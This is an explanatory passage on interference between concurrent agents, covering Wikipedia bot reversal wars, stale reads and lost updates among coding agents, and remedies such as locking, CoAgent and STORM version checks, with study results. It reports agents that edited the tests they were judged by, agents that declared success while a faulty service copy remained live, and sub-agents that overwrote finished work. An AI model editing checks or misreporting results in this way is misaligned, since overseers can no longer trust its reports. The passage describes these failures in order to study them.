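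A count of reversals is therefore a poor measure of conflict, because a reversal shows only that an earlier state has come back. It helps to know whether and how soon the first agent restores its change, but even a quick exchange can be routine. For example, when administrators lock an article against editing, one bot adds a notice, and when the lock expires, another bot removes it. If administrators lock the article repeatedly, it collects many such reversals.

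A better test is whether the reversals continue when nothing changes except the two agents' edits. Mathbot and FrescoBot would have carried on indefinitely, whereas Xqbot and DarknessBot had nothing to do once people stopped renaming the article. A test that counts how often impact-limited agents undo each other would need the same check, because an agent may have good reason to reverse an action when circumstances have changed.

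### Coding agents with outdated information

By 2026, coding assistants could run several copies of a language model in parallel on one program. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures of these teams are ones database engineers have studied for decades, and they give simple examples of two such failures.

The first is a stale read. Agent A reads a file of shared functions and starts writing code that calls one of them. Meanwhile agent B renames that function. A finishes its work using the old name, and the program breaks, although each agent did its own task correctly.

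In a lost update, agents A and B read the same version of a file. A speeds up one function and saves the file. B, still working from the old version, fixes a bug in another function and saves its own copy, which overwrites A's improvement. B had no reason to undo A's work and doesn't notice that it has.

Both problems are old, but language models make them more likely. Reading or saving a file takes milliseconds, while a model may spend minutes working out what to write. The copy of the file in its context, the text it works from, doesn't update until the model reads the file again.

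*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded a stale read on a running cluster of servers. A repair agent had to find and fix every service that ran a faulty version of a program, three in all. A release agent had to make a test copy of one of these services. It read the service's settings before the repair, so it copied the faulty version. The repair agent had listed the services to fix before the copy existed, so it did not fix the copy. Both agents reported success, but the faulty copy was ready to receive real traffic. The two agents never wrote to the same object, so giving each its own objects to change would not have prevented the error.

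### How often it happens

Results depend heavily on the tasks. Lyu and colleagues designed ten pairs of tasks to make agents conflict, and agents without coordination passed only 13 per cent of the trials.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, tested three coding assistants, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, on 354 programming tasks that were not designed to cause conflict. Each assistant attempted the tasks with and without the ability to start sub-agents. Annotators read the records of all 1,062 runs with sub-agents enabled and found 804 coordination failures in 650 of them. The most common type was uncoordinated writing to the same or related files (213 cases, or 26.5 per cent). In 120 of these cases, one agent overwrote the finished product. In one run, Codex's main agent had written and built a program when a sub-agent replaced two of its files with a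 different design, and the main agent had to reconcile the two designs.

The 26.5 per cent is a share of failures, not of all runs. At most about a fifth of the runs contained such a conflict, and some of those still produced a working program. Sub-agents also failed in other ways, for example by running out of time, so the study can't isolate the effect of overwriting. Claude Code solved 59 per cent of the short tasks with sub-agents enabled and 83 per cent without, but on the longest tasks, sub-agents raised its success rate from 7 to 21 per cent.

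Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, measured interference more directly, by counting the tests that fail only when the agents' changes are combined:

$$\Delta = \Big|\,F_{\text{merged}} \setminus \bigcup_i F_i\,\Big|$$

*F*ᵢ is the set of tests that fail when only agent *i*'s change is applied, and *F*_merged is the set that fail when all the changes are applied together. A test doesn't count if one change breaks it by itself.

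Xia and colleagues' first results showed far too much interference, for a reason much like the one on Wikipedia. They had run each agent's change through only its own task's tests, but the combined code through both tasks' tests. If one change by itself broke the other task's tests, the failure first appeared in the combined code and looked like interference. Some agents had also edited the tests, so Xia and colleagues discarded those edits and ran the same tests every time. Only one of 834 runs showed interference, using 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites.

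In a second experiment, a script changed Django functions that an agent had to use, and interference occurred in 105 of 108 runs. The first result probably understates the problem, because human developers had already reviewed the original changes and made them compatible. The second overstates it, because the script broke something every time. Xia and colleagues say that neither result shows how often interference occurs in everyday work.

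### Telling the other agent

The simplest remedy is to tell an agent what has changed. Xia and colleagues tested this in a synthetic setting. Each task added four small helper functions to a copy of Django, and an agent wrote code that called all four. Meanwhile, a script changed some of the helpers by renaming them, requiring an extra input or altering the type of result. The mean number of interference failures was 2.50 without notice and 0.04 with a message of about 130 tokens (word fragments) describing the change.

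The first number follows from the design, because the script changed one to four helpers, 2.5 on average, and each changed helper broke one piece of the agent's code. The fall to 0.04 shows that the model could use the information when given it. But the script generated the message from the change itself, so the message was complete, correct and available before the agent started. In the experiment with existing Django functions, a similar message rescued 89 of 108 runs. No one has tested whether agents can write such messages for each other while both are still working.

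### Locks, restarts and an agreed order

Databases prevent these errors with concurrency control, which ensures that simultaneous work has the same result as if the agents had worked one after another, in some order. Lyu and colleagues compared three methods.

With locking, an agent reserves everything it reads or writes until it has finished. Language-model agents read widely before they act, so they soon hold locks that the others need. They deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial, like the robots in the corridor. After a deadlock, one agent had to give up its work and start again. With the restart method, agents work freely, but the system discards the work of an agent that conflicts with another. This used 1.83 times as many tokens and took slightly longer than having the agents work in turn.

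The third method, CoAgent, sets an order for the agents before they start. If an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the system notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. Each tool comes with instructions for reversing its effect, which the system uses to undo and reapply changes that arrive in the wrong order. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, must wait until the earlier agents finish.

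The table gives the times for the case of the faulty test copy.

| Method | Seconds | Faulty copy left behind |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 | no |
| No coordination | 31.8 | yes |
| Locking | 53.1 | no |
| Restarting | 63.7 | no |
| CoAgent | 32.8 | no |

Over all ten pairs of tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents work in turn and used 15 per cent more tokens. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent misjudged how a notice it had received affected its task.

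The notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. If they went both ways, they could create another cycle. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 16. One agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and the other must set *y* to half of *x*. Both act at once, and both numbers become 8. Each agent then learns that the number it used has changed and corrects its result to 4, then to 2, and so on without end. With a fixed order, the first agent sets *x* to 8 and receives no notices. The second learns of the 8, sets *y* to 4 and stops.

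### Versions that expose a stale read

Many teams of coding agents avoid interference by giving each agent its own copy of the program and merging the copies at the end. The agents then discover their conflicts only after they have built on incompatible assumptions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, instead put all the agents in one workspace and gave each file a version number that rises with every change. Their system, STORM, accepts an agent's change only if

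$$v_g^{\text{read}} = v_g^{\text{now}} \quad \text{for every file } g \text{ the agent has read}$$

If another agent has changed one of those files, STORM rejects the write, shows the agent the current version of the file it tried to change, and lists the other files that have changed. STORM also briefly reserves the file for the agent, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's attempts.

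Liu and colleagues tested this on 16 Python libraries. The benchmark's designers had removed the libraries' code but kept their tests. A manager agent divided the work among up to four other agents. The table shows the average percentage of tests passed per library.

| Language model | One agent | Separate copies | Shared workspace with versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
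| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |

When small and large libraries were weighted equally, the shared workspace with version checks beat separate copies with all three models, but a single agent beat both with two of them. When all the tests were pooled, which gave large libraries most of the weight, the shared workspace came first with all three. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its lead over separate copies was greatest for libraries whose files depend heavily on each other, where it scored 71 per cent against 36.

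None of these controls would have stopped Mathbot and FrescoBot. The two bots rarely, if ever, worked at the same time. Each read the current page, made a valid change and finished, which is what concurrency control is meant to ensure. Their rules were incompatible, so someone had to change one of the rules.

However, version checks could also matter for agents with an impact penalty, because a baseline can go stale too. Suppose B uses a stepwise baseline but builds it from a copy of the page that it read before A added the link. The baseline then lacks the link, so B's penalty is 0.5 for leaving it and 0.2 for removing it, as it was with a starting-state baseline, and the cycle starts again. A system like STORM would reject the removal and send B the current page. Once B rebuilt its baseline from that page, the penalty for removing the link would be 0.7.
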